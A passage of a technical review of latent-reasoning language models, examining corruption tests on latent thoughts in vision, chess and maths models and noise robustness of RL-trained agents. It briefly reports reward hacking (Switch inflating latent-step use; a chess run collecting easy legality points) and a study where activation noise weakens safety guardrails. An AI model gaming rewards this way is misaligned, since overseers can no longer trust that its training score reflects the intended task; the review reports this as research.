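Written reasoning mattered much more. Misled reasoning halved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on clean questions, and clean reasoning restored almost all of its accuracy on altered ones. Qwen2.5-VL, which lost 17 points on V\*, is a closer comparison because all three vision models were built on it. However, written reasoning may state the answer, which would let a model copy the answer without following the steps.

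Among the text models with latent thoughts, CoLaR followed the transplanted thoughts almost completely, while RoT was nearly unaffected by them. However, CoLaR failed Seddik and Fard's test of whether a thought recovers what written reasoning would supply. The two CoLaR results can both be right, because a model may depend heavily on a thought that contains much less than the written steps would.

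### Closing the bypass

Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, removed the model's other sources of information about the image. Before doing so, they confirmed that existing models make little use of the content of their latent states. They replaced these states with ones from a blank image, ones from an example with a different answer, or noise with the same magnitude as each original vector. The score of one model, UniVLR, changed by at most half a point under any of the three replacements.

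Their own method, CVRR, starts by running the image and question together through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By then, the hidden states at the question's positions already hold a lot of information about the image. CVRR passes these states through layer 21 again three times, with the image's vectors available each time. If h is the current state and h̃ is the layer's new output, each pass updates the state to

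h′ = 0.5 × h + 0.5 × h̃.

It then discards the image's vectors and the original cache. The upper layers receive only the final state, and the lower layers use a cache computed from the question without the image. Any information about the image in the answer must therefore come through the final state.

Corrupting that state did severe damage on V\*:

| Final state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 81.2% |
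| From a blank image | 36.1% |
| Length-matched noise | 35.6% |
| From an example with a different answer | 14.0% |

The noise preserved the length of every vector, so a change in length can't explain the drop. A version retrained without any information from the image scored 37.2%, so the noise removed almost exactly what the image had contributed. The wrong state lowered the score more than noise did because it led the model towards a specific wrong answer.

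Park and colleagues also swapped states between pairs of similar images that share a question but have different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. This confirms that the bypass is closed, but the result couldn't have been very different, because after the swap the upper layers receive exactly what they would receive for the other image. With two possible answers, the model is right only when it would have been wrong about the other image, which is 100 − 73.3 = 26.7% of the time.

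Reliance on the latent visual tokens clearly rose, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. The fine-tuned control in this table was trained on the same data but kept its normal access to the image and had no recurrent steps.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned control | CVRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 79.6% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| MMVP, both questions in a pair right | 47.3% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| BLINK | 55.0% | 53.0% | 55.2% |
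| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 50.8% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

CVRR did better than the original model on V\* and MMVP, about the same on BLINK and worse on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Its lead over the control, from a single training run, was one question on V\* and about 2 points on each of the last two benchmarks. Most of its gain on MMVP therefore seems to come from the training data.

Closing the bypass doesn't work for every method. When Park and colleagues retrained six existing latent models under the same restriction, none scored above 39.8% on V\*. CVRR avoided this by starting from states that already held most of the relevant information. Without further passes, those states scored 75.4% on V\* but only 22.7% on MMVP pairs. So the extra passes help, but dependence on the final state doesn't show that all the reasoning happens there.

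### Before and after reinforcement learning

Neither CVRR nor the five versions of LVR from Zhang and colleagues had a reinforcement learning stage, and the ILVR model in the table at the start of this section had only supervised fine-tuning. The published methods for LVR, LanteRn and Monet include reinforcement learning. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* does not make clear whether the LVR model it tested had this training, since one table labels the model as trained with reinforcement learning and another calls it a base model.

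That paper does compare LanteRn and Monet before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that both models behave similarly at the two stages. This holds for LanteRn, but Monet's response to unrealistic vectors changed a great deal. The table gives retention ratios calculated from the paper's scores.

| Monet's tokens | VisCoT, before | VisCoT, after | GQA, before | GQA, after |
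|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another image's | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise | 93% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| Zeros | 54% | 102% | 48% | 101% |
| None | 103% | 100% | 47% | 101% |

Replacing Monet's latent visual tokens with another image's barely hurt its performance before or after reinforcement learning, so there is no sign that this training made Monet use the tokens' content. Monet sometimes needed normal-looking vectors before the training, but not afterwards.

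The way the researchers collected answers weakens this comparison. After reinforcement learning, Monet sometimes stopped without giving a final answer when its tokens were corrupted or missing. The researchers then added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it finish. The earlier version always gave an answer in the expected form, so it didn't need this step. If the researchers had counted missing answers as wrong, the later version would have looked less robust. Corruption may have harmed its ability to finish a reply more than its ability to work out the answer.

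## What did the same tests show before and after reinforcement learning?

Kshirsagar's chess model made no measurable use of the content of its latent thoughts before or after reinforcement learning. After the training, it did slightly better when zeros replaced the thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust without making it rely on its thoughts. The tests support the claim about content well, but the claim about robustness depends mostly on a comparison between one legal move and nine.

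In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three similar tests on a model that solves maths problems. They found much the same pattern but concluded that the latent steps help the model solve the problems.

### Training the chess model

Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Each position came with a best move, checked by the chess engine Stockfish, and an explanation in five sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement. After learning to imitate these examples, the model gave a legal move in 38 of 100 test positions.

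Kshirsagar then trained the model in stages, as in Coconut, replacing each written section with two latent thoughts. Replacing one section raised the share of legal moves to 46%, and replacing two raised it to 48%. Replacing three lowered it to 19%, so Kshirsagar stopped and went back to the version with two sections replaced. That version has four latent thoughts, but it can bypass them by using the sections on captures, threats and improvement, which it still writes out before it moves, or by attending to the board, which it can do throughout.

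Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 GRPO steps, with four sampled answers per position. An illegal move, a malformed answer or a false claim of checkmate earned −1. A legal move earned

reward = e^(−loss/120),

where the loss is how far the move falls short of Stockfish's best one, in hundredths of a pawn. A loss of 50 earns about 0.66 and a loss of 200 about 0.19. The quality of a move therefore counts only if the move is legal. In an earlier run with written reasoning, Kshirsagar had simply added points for legality to points for quality. That model collected the easy points for legality while the quality of its moves got worse.

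### Why the reward doesn't reach the thoughts

Leaving out its safeguards, GRPO's update is a sum over the words that the model sampled:

update ∝ Σ advantage × gradient of log p(word).

A latent thought has no term in this sum, because the model computes it instead of sampling it. The reward could still influence the thoughts indirectly, because the probabilities of the later words depend on them. The software could carry the gradient from those probabilities back to the calculation that produced the thoughts, as it does in Coconut's supervised training. But Kshirsagar reports that the gradient reaches only the words after the thoughts, so this run evidently didn't do that.

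Reinforcement learning could also change the thoughts as a side effect of changing the weights. Kshirsagar compared the thoughts that the model produced for different boards and found an average cosine similarity of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. He takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning did not change the thoughts. But the figure measures similarity between boards within one version of the model, so it could have stayed about the same even if training had shifted the thoughts for every board in the same way. Comparing each board's thoughts before and after training would show whether they changed.

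The thoughts were already almost the same for every board before reinforcement learning began, so they held little content for the model to start using, and the reward had no direct way to add any. Unsurprisingly, the model didn't come to rely on their content. The result may not carry over to models whose thoughts vary more.

### What the model gained

With its thoughts intact, the model made legal moves 61% of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 48%, and its false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to 0. Its moves did not improve by Stockfish's standard, matching the engine's first choice 10% of the time before and 9% after, about the same as picking legal moves at random. Kshirsagar cites two earlier groups that also found no accuracy gain from reinforcement learning on models with latent reasoning.

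The rise in legal moves may come entirely from the drop in false checkmate claims. The last column below excludes positions where the model claimed checkmate, assuming none of those claims came with a legal move.

| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates | Legal share of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 38 | 28 | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after | 52 | 0 | 52% |
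| Latent thoughts, before | 48 | 19 | 59% |
| Latent thoughts, after | 61 | 0 | 61% |

Before reinforcement learning, the latent model gave a move in 81 of 100 positions, and 48 of those moves were legal. Afterwards it gave a move in all 100, and about the same share were legal. So it seems to have learned mainly to make a move instead of declaring the game over. This comparison is rough because the positions where it used to claim checkmate may be unusual. But the written-reasoning model shows the same pattern.

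Learning to stop making false checkmate claims wouldn't require latent thoughts. It might not require much attention to the board either, since none of the 100 test positions was a real checkmate and a model could avoid every false claim by never claiming checkmate. The false claims were already formulaic before reinforcement learning. Their explanations, even for unrelated boards, resembled each other far more than the model's explanations of real moves did.

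### Six conditions at each stage

Kshirsagar tested each version with its thoughts intact and with them corrupted in five ways. The fixed substitute was an average of real thoughts from 30 other boards. Each noise vector had the same length as that average, but its direction was drawn at random for each of the four positions. Length-matched removal replaced each thought with the embedding of a padding token. The last two columns below give the retention ratios.

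| Corruption | Legal moves before | Legal moves after | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% | | |
| Fixed substitute | 48% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Norm-matched noise | 48% | 60% | 100% | 103% |
| Removal | 44% | 57% | 92% | 98% |
| Length-matched removal | 39% | 53% | 81% | 91% |
| Zeroing | 1% | 9% | 2% | 16% |

Without corruption, the model scored 58% here after reinforcement learning, although it scored 61% earlier. Kshirsagar attributes the difference to rounding in the software. A three-point gap can therefore arise without any corruption.

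Neither the fixed substitute nor the noise lowered the number of legal moves at either stage. Replacing the thoughts with zeros ruined both versions' performance, but removing the thoughts altogether did little harm, so nearly all the damage must have come from the zeros themselves rather than from losing what the thoughts contained. Monet responded the same way on VisCoT before its reinforcement learning.

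Noise is a stronger test of content than the fixed substitute. Averaging over boards hardly alters thoughts that were already so similar, whereas noise destroys their direction too. But the average seems to run over the four positions as well as the boards, and thoughts at different positions have cosines of only 0.31 to 0.64. If all four have the same length and a typical cosine of ρ with each other, the length of their average is

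√((1 + 3ρ)/4)

times the original length. That gives 69% for ρ = 0.31 and 85% for ρ = 0.64. The noise was therefore probably 15% to 30% shorter than the real thoughts, although Kshirsagar describes the substitute as leaving their scale untouched.

The noise's shorter length doesn't weaken the finding about content, because the model still worked when the vectors were wrong in both length and direction. But the evidence on magnitude is incomplete, because no test used noise of the full usual length, or of any length between roughly 70% of it and zero. The collapse might begin at half the usual length, or only at exactly zero, where normalisation has nothing to rescale.

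The noise result is stronger evidence than the cosine of 0.992. Two thoughts with that cosine can each still have a board-specific part with about 9% of the vector's length, which is enough to hold a lot of information in a vector of 5,120 numbers. Noise destroys that part too, yet the model played just as many legal moves.

Kshirsagar also looked for content with J-lens, a tool that converts a hidden state into the words the model is likely to produce later. J-lens identified the piece the model was about to name roughly 94% of the time on written chess analysis, but its output on the latent thoughts was mostly incoherent. This fits the other results, although a tool calibrated on written text might miss information that the model stores differently at latent positions.

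The model can still use a thought's position after noise overwrites the thought. The test therefore rules out reliance on the contents of the fed-back vector, but not on computation at that position. Removing the position rules out most of the reliance on that computation, at least for this model.

### How strong is the evidence for robustness?

Under zeroing, the retention ratio rose from 1/48 (0.021) before reinforcement learning to 9/58 (0.155) afterwards, a gap of 0.134. Kshirsagar resampled the boards 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 0.050 to 0.231 for this gap. The interval still excludes zero after a correction for testing five corruptions. The gaps for the other four corruptions are not clearly different from zero.

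Counting lost moves reverses the order, since the earlier version lost 47 legal moves under zeroing and the later one lost 49. Kshirsagar reports both measures and prefers the ratio, because the later version had more legal moves to lose. That is reasonable, but both measures depend on just ten legal moves played under zeroing. If the two versions were equally likely to play a legal move under zeroing, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about one time in fifty. So the choice of boards probably doesn't explain the difference, but something other than better tolerance of corrupted thoughts might.

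Kshirsagar later repeated the tests on 1,000 boards, using only the version trained with reinforcement learning. An answer counts as well-formed if it has the required structure and contains a readable move. The fourth column is the percentage of legal moves divided by the percentage of well-formed answers.

| Corruption | Well-formed answers | Legal moves | Legal share of well-formed answers | Retention ratio |
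|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | |
| Fixed substitute | 100.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Norm-matched noise | 100.0% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 98% |
| Removal | 100.0% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 96% |
| Length-matched removal | 83.3% | 46.1% | 55.3% | 81% |
| Zeroing | 19.0% | 11.3% | 59.5% | 20% |

With zeros in place of its thoughts, the model gave a well-formed answer only 19% of the time, but those answers contained legal moves about as often as usual. Zeroing therefore seems to stop the model from finishing an answer, not to make it choose worse moves. (The boards on which it still managed to answer may have been easier ones.)

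Results on the original 100 boards were similar. Under zeroing, the later version's move matched its undisturbed move on 14 boards. An early calculation put the match rate at 87.5% because it wrongly left out unreadable answers, which implies that only 16 moves were readable and 14 of those matched.

The increase from one legal move to nine may therefore mean that reinforcement learning made the model better at completing an answer despite disruption. This is plausible because GRPO penalised malformed answers. Kshirsagar doesn't say how many of the earlier version's answers were well-formed when zeros replaced its thoughts, so this explanation remains untested.

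A pattern that Kshirsagar emphasises does not hold in the larger sample. With 100 boards, the later version's advantage in retention grew steadily with the severity of the damage, from 0.00 for the fixed substitute through 0.03, 0.07 and 0.10 to 0.13 for zeroing. With the later version's 1,000-board results, the gaps become 0.00, −0.02, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.18. Under length-matched removal, the later version keeps 81% of its performance, the same as the earlier version did on 100 boards. The sample sizes differ, so the comparison is not ideal, but only the gap under zeroing still looks substantial.

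The evidence about content, by contrast, gets stronger. Noise lowered the share of legal moves by 1.2 points. Given how many answers changed in each direction, the true effect probably lies between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 0.2. Removal lowered the share by 2.0 points, with a p-value of 0.021, which would not be significant after the correction Kshirsagar applied to the smaller sample.

The model may have seen most of the 1,000 boards during reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar took the original 100 from a pool of 4,500 and set aside the other 4,400 for training. The larger sample includes the original 100 and continues down the same shuffled list, so its other 900 boards probably come from the training pool. The model did no better on the larger sample than on the original 100, so the overlap may not have mattered much.

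The better tolerance of zeros, if it is real, may not come from the reward. Another 150 steps of imitation might have had the same effect, and Kshirsagar did not train a control model to check. Each version also comes from a single training run, so the interval of 0.050 to 0.231 covers uncertainty about the choice of boards but not chance differences between runs.

Kshirsagar also bases the case for robustness on how often the model played the same move with noise as without it, which was on 82% of boards before reinforcement learning and 91% afterwards. The number of changed moves fell from 18 to 9, a difference that chance could produce somewhat more than one time in twenty. It might also mean only that the later version preferred its first choice more strongly, so a small disturbance was less likely to change the move.

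### Changes in the weights

Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights, not its reasoning in latent thoughts. All training acts through the weights, and changed weights could in principle make better use of the latent thoughts, but the corruption tests make this unlikely here.

Measured by squared size, 86.2% of the change in the weights was in the MLP blocks. A large share is expected, because these blocks hold most of a layer's weights. But one matrix in each block, the gate, accounted for 56.5% of the total change, while the other two MLP matrices, which are the same size, accounted for 18.7% and 10.9%. The gate controls how much each number in the block's expanded list contributes.

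The change in each matrix was also concentrated in about 2.5 independent directions on average, although LoRA allowed up to 32. In the matrix that changed most, 89% of the change lay along a single direction.

These results don't establish what the changes do. Kshirsagar proposes copying the dominant directions into the model from before reinforcement learning to see whether it plays more legal moves. The same experiment could test whether those directions make the model more tolerant of zeros.

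### Letting the reward reach the thoughts

Kshirsagar also trained a version in which the reward could influence the thoughts. At each latent position, the model scored possible next words as usual. The software kept the top 20, added random numbers (Gumbel noise) to their scores, and fed the embedding of the highest-scoring word back into the model. The gradient could then flow through the probabilities used to choose that word.

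Over 150 steps, the share of legal moves rose from 44% to 50%, compared with 48% to 61% in the main run. False checkmates fell from 26 to 15. Excluding false checkmates, the legal share was 59% both before and after, so this run doesn't seem to have improved the moves themselves either.

Kshirsagar takes this as further evidence that the content of thoughts doesn't help. The evidence is weak, because the run replaced each hidden state with the embedding of a single word, and the main supposed advantage of latent thoughts is that they don't commit to one word. Kshirsagar also acknowledges that the method only approximates the true gradient. He reports no corruption tests on this model, so the model might have started to use its thoughts without playing better.

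### Switch, a maths model with the same pattern

Yang and colleagues trained Switch, a model based on Qwen3-8B that controls when it reasons in latent steps. It writes ordinary text until it produces a marker that begins a latent block. It then runs at least four latent steps, feeding its last hidden state back in each time, and produces a second marker to return to text.

During supervised training, the model first learned to put the markers around passages where the base model had been unsure of the next word. Latent steps then gradually replaced the text between the markers. GRPO followed, with rewards for a correct answer, well-formed markers, and using latent steps in a correct answer.

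The markers are ordinary tokens with probabilities, so the reward can influence when Switch enters a latent block. It doesn't directly influence the latent vectors. The abstract describes gradients that pass through the latent computation, but according to the appendix, latent steps run with gradients turned off. Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that the supervised stage mainly determines what the latent vectors are like.

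Switch's reported accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 66.7% before reinforcement learning to 79.3% after. A model trained to reason entirely in words scored 80.6%. Latent steps are a small part of what Switch does. Its correct answers that used them averaged about 7 latent steps and 1,200 tokens of visible text.

Yang and colleagues then zeroed the vectors fed into the latent steps, replaced them with norm-matched noise, or skipped the steps. They used problems where Switch had taken latent steps and answered correctly, so its accuracy without these changes was 100%. Accuracy fell to 33.3% with zeros, 90.5% with noise, and 81.0% when they skipped the steps.

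Yang and colleagues don't state how many problems this involved, but the percentages fit 21 problems exactly, with 14 lost to zeroing, 2 to noise and 4 to skipping. A larger multiple of 21 would also fit. The accuracies on unselected problems were 42%, 72% and 70%, which would fit a sample of 50. The version with full test logs used latent steps on 58% of MATH-500 problems and got 67.8% of those right, so about 20 of every 50 problems should meet both conditions, which is close to 21. If they had run the tests on all 500 problems, the selected group would have had nearly 200.

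Noise and skipping differed by two answers on the 21 problems, and a loss of 2 in 21 is consistent with a true loss anywhere from about 1% to 30%. On the unselected problems, accuracy was 72% with noise, while the same version scored 72.6% on all of MATH-500 with its latent steps intact.

Selecting only correct answers also exaggerates the harm, because corruption can then lower accuracy but not raise it. Much of the difference between the two studies' noise results disappears if we select from the chess results in the same way, keeping only the 567 boards where the undisturbed model played a legal move, though Kshirsagar calls the difference a real and unresolved disagreement.

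| Corruption | Chess model, legal moves lost | Switch, correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched noise | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Removal or skipping | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| Zeroing | 80.4% | 66.7% |

In the chess study, 21 boards went from an illegal move to a legal one under noise, which offset most of the 33 that went the other way. Switch selected problems the model had already got right, so accuracy on them could not rise. Even a harmless change, such as the rounding that moved the chess model's score from 61% to 58%, could lower it.

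### What reinforcement learning changed in Switch

Yang and colleagues don't report the corruption tests separately for Switch before and after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether this training changed how much Switch relies on latent content. The training did make Switch more selective about using latent steps. The share of problems on which it used them fell from 81% to 58%. At places where the training data marked a switch, the average probability of entering a latent block fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

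The Switch paper also reports that accuracy on the problems where the model used latent steps rose by 12.6 points, from 66.7% to 79.3%. But its detailed log lists 67.8% for the version with the 58% usage rate, which would be a rise of only about one point. The 79.3% figure is also the overall accuracy of a different, stronger run. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because the two versions used latent steps on different problems.

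A model can use latent steps more often without benefiting from them. When training continued well past the chosen stopping point, Switch used latent steps on every problem, and the number of latent blocks per problem rose from about one to about 13, while its average reward fell. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking.

### Two interpretations of the same pattern

Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs a specific computation that the answer depends on. They argue that replacing the hidden state with zeros destroys this computation, that a random vector of the same length preserves what they call local geometry, and that skipping the step bypasses the computation. But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so if the answer depended on the specific hidden state, a random vector should do serious damage too.

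A weaker version of their conclusion could still be right. The extra positions may help regardless of which vectors they receive, as pause tokens can. Skipping them would then do more harm than noise, as it did in Switch, but only two answers support that difference.

On Kshirsagar's interpretation, neither model has been shown to use the content of its thoughts. The 1,000-board results make this convincing for the chess model. Switch was tested on too few problems to rule out a moderate loss from noise, and storing intermediate results may be more useful in maths than in chess. When Yang and colleagues converted the first latent step of a trigonometry problem into words, the candidates included "angle", "arc" and "inverse". They warn that these words are not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

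Neither study swapped thoughts between inputs. Kshirsagar writes that swapping in another board's thought doesn't hurt performance, but none of his six conditions includes such a swap. It would be a weak test in the chess model anyway, because the thoughts are nearly identical, but it could be decisive in Switch. If vectors from another problem did more harm than a harmless rerun, that would show Switch uses their content. If swaps and noise were both harmless but skipping the vectors was not, the benefit would come from the extra positions.

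The model's download page, LARK-Lab's *SWITCH*, links to the final weights and the code, so other researchers could run these tests on all 500 problems. To learn whether reinforcement learning changed anything, they would also need the version from before that training.

To test the claim about robustness, researchers would need to train several chess models with reinforcement learning and matching models with the same amount of extra imitation. They would then test both groups with noise at a half, a tenth and a hundredth of the usual length, counting malformed answers separately from illegal moves. This would show whether the reward improves tolerance of unusual vectors or just makes the model more likely to finish its answer.

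## Does reinforcement learning, or other training, make models tolerate corruption in general?

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to make models tolerate corruption in general. Agents trained this way can fail under mild noise, and extra imitation training gave one small model no lasting protection. Adding noise during training helps, but mostly against some kinds of damage and only if the noise is strong enough. The chess model's better tolerance of zeros may therefore be specific to that model, or to how it finishes its answers.

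### Agents that fail under mild noise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to act in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the model has up to 50 steps to do a household chore, such as putting two bars of soap in a bin. In WebShop, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. They trained it with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO for long tasks where most of the reward comes at the end.

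They then disturbed the channels of each MLP block, which are the numbers in its expanded list. Their noise multiplies each channel h by a random factor:

h′ = (1 + ξ) × h,

where ξ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.2, a channel with the value 10 typically ends up between 8 and 12, one with the value 0.1 ends up between 0.08 and 0.12, and a zero stays zero. The noise is therefore always in proportion to the signal, unlike noise of a fixed size.

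The change to the list as a whole is small. The added part is typically at a right angle to the original and σ times as long, so at σ = 0.2 the list gets about 2% longer and turns by about 11 degrees. Yet success fell from 57.0% to 18.7% on WebShop and from 87.6% to 65.0% on ALFWorld.

Wang and colleagues also applied dropout to the same channels. Setting a random share p of them to zero turns the list by an angle whose sine is √p, so we can match the two corruptions by angle.

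| Corruption | Typical turn | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| Noise, σ = 0.10 | 5.7° | 45.9% | 84.8% |
| Dropout, 1% | 5.7° | 44.3% | 83.0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.15 | 8.5° | 32.7% | 79.8% |
| Dropout, 2% | 8.1° | 35.2% | 79.8% |
| Noise, σ = 0.20 | 11.3° | 18.7% | 65.0% |
| Dropout, 4% | 11.5° | 18.6% | 63.5% |

The two do almost the same harm at the same angle. Neither changes the length by more than about 2%, so the harm presumably comes from the change in direction.

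GPT-2 tolerated larger rotations in Heimersheim's tests, but those were applied to only a single hidden state. Here the noise affects every layer at every token throughout a task.

Which channels are damaged also matters. Success on WebShop was 12.2% after dropping a random 5% of channels, but 49.9% after dropping the 5% with the smallest estimated effect on the model's loss.

### Was it the reinforcement learning?

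These results show that the agents are fragile after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report no scores for the model before this training, so we can't tell whether the training made it more fragile, less fragile or neither.

They contrast their agents with models that answer a single question, which other researchers have compressed a good deal with little loss. But small errors do more damage in long tasks, however the model was trained. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row. If noise lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 95%, the chance of finishing drops from about 90% to 60%. Small models also tend to be easier to disrupt, as canarypwn found with corrupted caches.

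The retention ratio depended heavily on the task. With the same starting model and algorithm, it was 33% on WebShop and 74% on ALFWorld at σ = 0.2. Testing in only one environment would therefore lead to very different conclusions about how fragile such agents are, depending on which one was used.

In some failures, the agent chose sensible actions but did not format them correctly or finish the task. In one ALFWorld example, the disturbed agent named a sensible action but left out the tags that the environment requires, and six of its nine outputs had this kind of fault. In a WebShop example, an agent with weights rounded to six bits found the product, chose the right colour and then clicked on the size twelve times in a row without buying it. These cases are hand-picked, but they resemble the chess model's trouble with finishing an answer when zeros replaced its thoughts.

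### More imitation doesn't help much

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested whether longer fine-tuning alone makes a model tolerate corruption. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B on 7,000 GSM8K examples, varying either the number of passes through the same examples or the number of unique examples, with repeats making up the rest of the 7,000. They then added Gaussian noise of the same strength to the activations at every layer and graded each reply by its last number.

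The versions with more training started with higher accuracy, but under strong noise all the versions were about equally accurate. Shahani and Scheutz conclude that deeper fine-tuning doesn't make a model more resilient.

I would conclude only that more fine-tuning gave no advantage under strong noise. Any model stops working if the noise is strong enough, so scores must eventually converge. The retention ratio can also make the better model look worse. If one version scores 20% when intact and another scores 10%, and both score 5% under noise, the first has kept a quarter of its performance and the second has kept half. Intermediate noise levels are more informative, and the choice between absolute scores and ratios matters there.

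The noise was also the same size regardless of how large the activations were. If longer training made some activations larger, the noise would have been weaker relative to them, and the experiment didn't control for this.

The abstract of the paper's first version says that deeper *safety* fine-tuning gives no extra protection, which goes beyond this experiment because the fine-tuning was on maths. In separate tests, noise weakened the safety behaviour of most of the models tested. Qwen2.5 was an exception. Its developers had used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning may build behaviour more deeply into the weights.

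The researchers did not train any model with reinforcement learning to test whether it makes models tolerate corruption. Qwen2.5 was also trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion for its predecessor, and its architecture and other parts of its training had changed. The model also did not really withstand the noise. As the noise got stronger, it went straight from normal replies to incoherent ones or none at all.

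### Stronger pathways inside the model

Reinforcement learning might help models tolerate corruption somewhat. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training and found that it strengthened and diversified their internal pathways.

A pathway here runs from the output of one attention or MLP block to the input of a later one. To estimate how much a pathway matters, Zhang and colleagues calculate what would happen to the model's loss if they removed the output O from the later block's input:

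change in loss ≈ −(gradient of the loss) · O.

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each number in the input changes. If O is (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.05), the estimate is −(0.3 − 0.2) = −0.1. "Activation intensity" is the average size of these estimates, ignoring their signs. The table shows how it changed on GSM8K, using the longest excerpts of the models' answers that fit in memory. Entropy measures how varied the pathway scores are.

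| Model | Training added after SFT | Activation intensity | Entropy of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.137 → 0.323 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.169 → 0.266 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.160 → 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.114 → 0.128 |

PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO developed. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand instead of sampling new ones. Zhang and colleagues think DPO has weaker effects because a model that keeps sampling new answers is exposed to more varied reasoning and has to use more of its pathways. However, only the Qwen2.5 pair used DPO, so the difference could also come from the model. The increases also varied. DeepSeek-Math's intensity rose by only 2% on a set of college maths questions and fell on the shortest GSM8K excerpts.

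Stronger signals could withstand noise partly because noise of a fixed size changes the direction of a longer vector less. This advantage disappears if the experimenter scales the noise to the vector, as with norm-matched noise or Wang and colleagues' multiplicative noise.

Redundancy could help even then, because independent errors partly cancel. If one pathway contributes 4 to a later block with 20% noise, the noise is 0.8. If four pathways instead contribute 1 each, with the same 20% noise but independent errors, the total is still 4 and the combined noise is about 0.4.

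The study doesn't test either idea, because it never adds noise and checks whether the models still get the right answers. Activation intensity isn't a measure of vector length, since it can rise either because O gets longer or because the loss becomes more sensitive to O. A higher intensity means that removing a typical pathway should change the loss more. If the estimate is accurate, these models would be more vulnerable to zeroing after reinforcement learning, at least when a single pathway is removed. Entropy measures how varied the scores are, which doesn't show that two pathways carry the same information and could replace each other.

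### Training with noise

A more direct way to make a model tolerate corruption is to corrupt it during training. Suppose one setting of the model earns a reward of 0.9 normally but 0.3 when noise disturbs it, while another earns 0.8 with or without noise. Training without noise favours the first setting. If noise disturbs the model half the time during training, the first setting averages only 0.6, so training favours the second.

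Wang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with ordinary reinforcement learning:

- The Gaussian baseline applies multiplicative noise with σ = 0.10 to every MLP channel. Each training step gets a new random draw, which stays fixed while the agent attempts its tasks and the model updates.
- SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for the small change to the channels that would hurt most and trains the model under that change. At a strength of 0.1 it made performance collapse, so they reduced it to 0.005.
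- SPrPO, their own method, adds less noise to channels where noise matters more.

SPrPO sets the noise for each channel to

σ = ρ × m / √S,

where S is the squared gradient of the training objective with respect to that channel's noise, m is an estimate of how much the current update will improve the model, and ρ sets the overall strength. If S is four times as large for one channel as for another, it gets half as much noise.

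Sensitive channels get less noise because an update that helps on average can still do harm under many draws of noise. Wang and colleagues prove that an update helps under at least 90% of draws if a lower bound on its average gain is at least three times the standard deviation of the gain across draws. Putting less noise on sensitive channels reduces that standard deviation.

But the theory doesn't establish that a model keeps its unperturbed performance; only experiments can test that. Under its definition, a model is robust if its score under most perturbations is not far below its *average score under perturbation*, so a model that always scored zero when perturbed would count as robust.

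| Training | WebShop, intact | WebShop, σ = 0.2 | ALFWorld, intact | ALFWorld, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.0% | 18.7% | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Gaussian | 50.6% | 17.9% | 89.1% | 72.3% |
| SAM | 52.3% | 15.2% | 86.9% | 66.8% |
| SPrPO | 60.0% | 30.1% | 91.9% | 75.9% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. Under noise, SPrPO scores about 11 points higher than training without noise in both environments, a gap several times the standard deviation between runs. However, each SPrPO training step takes about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long.

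Further runs on WebShop suggest where the gain comes from. The last column gives the retention ratio.

| Training noise | Intact | σ = 0.2 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 18.7% | 33% |
| SPrPO, ρ = 0.1 | 55.3% | 17.7% | 32% |
| SPrPO, ρ = 0.2 | 60.0% | 30.1% | 50% |
| SPrPO, ρ = 0.3 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 54% |
| ρ = 0.2, ignoring sensitivity | 48.8% | 27.1% | 55% |

Weak noise did not improve tolerance, while strong noise raised the retention ratio to 50% or more, even when the method ignored sensitivity. Sparing the sensitive channels seems mainly to protect the intact model's score. With only three runs per row, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

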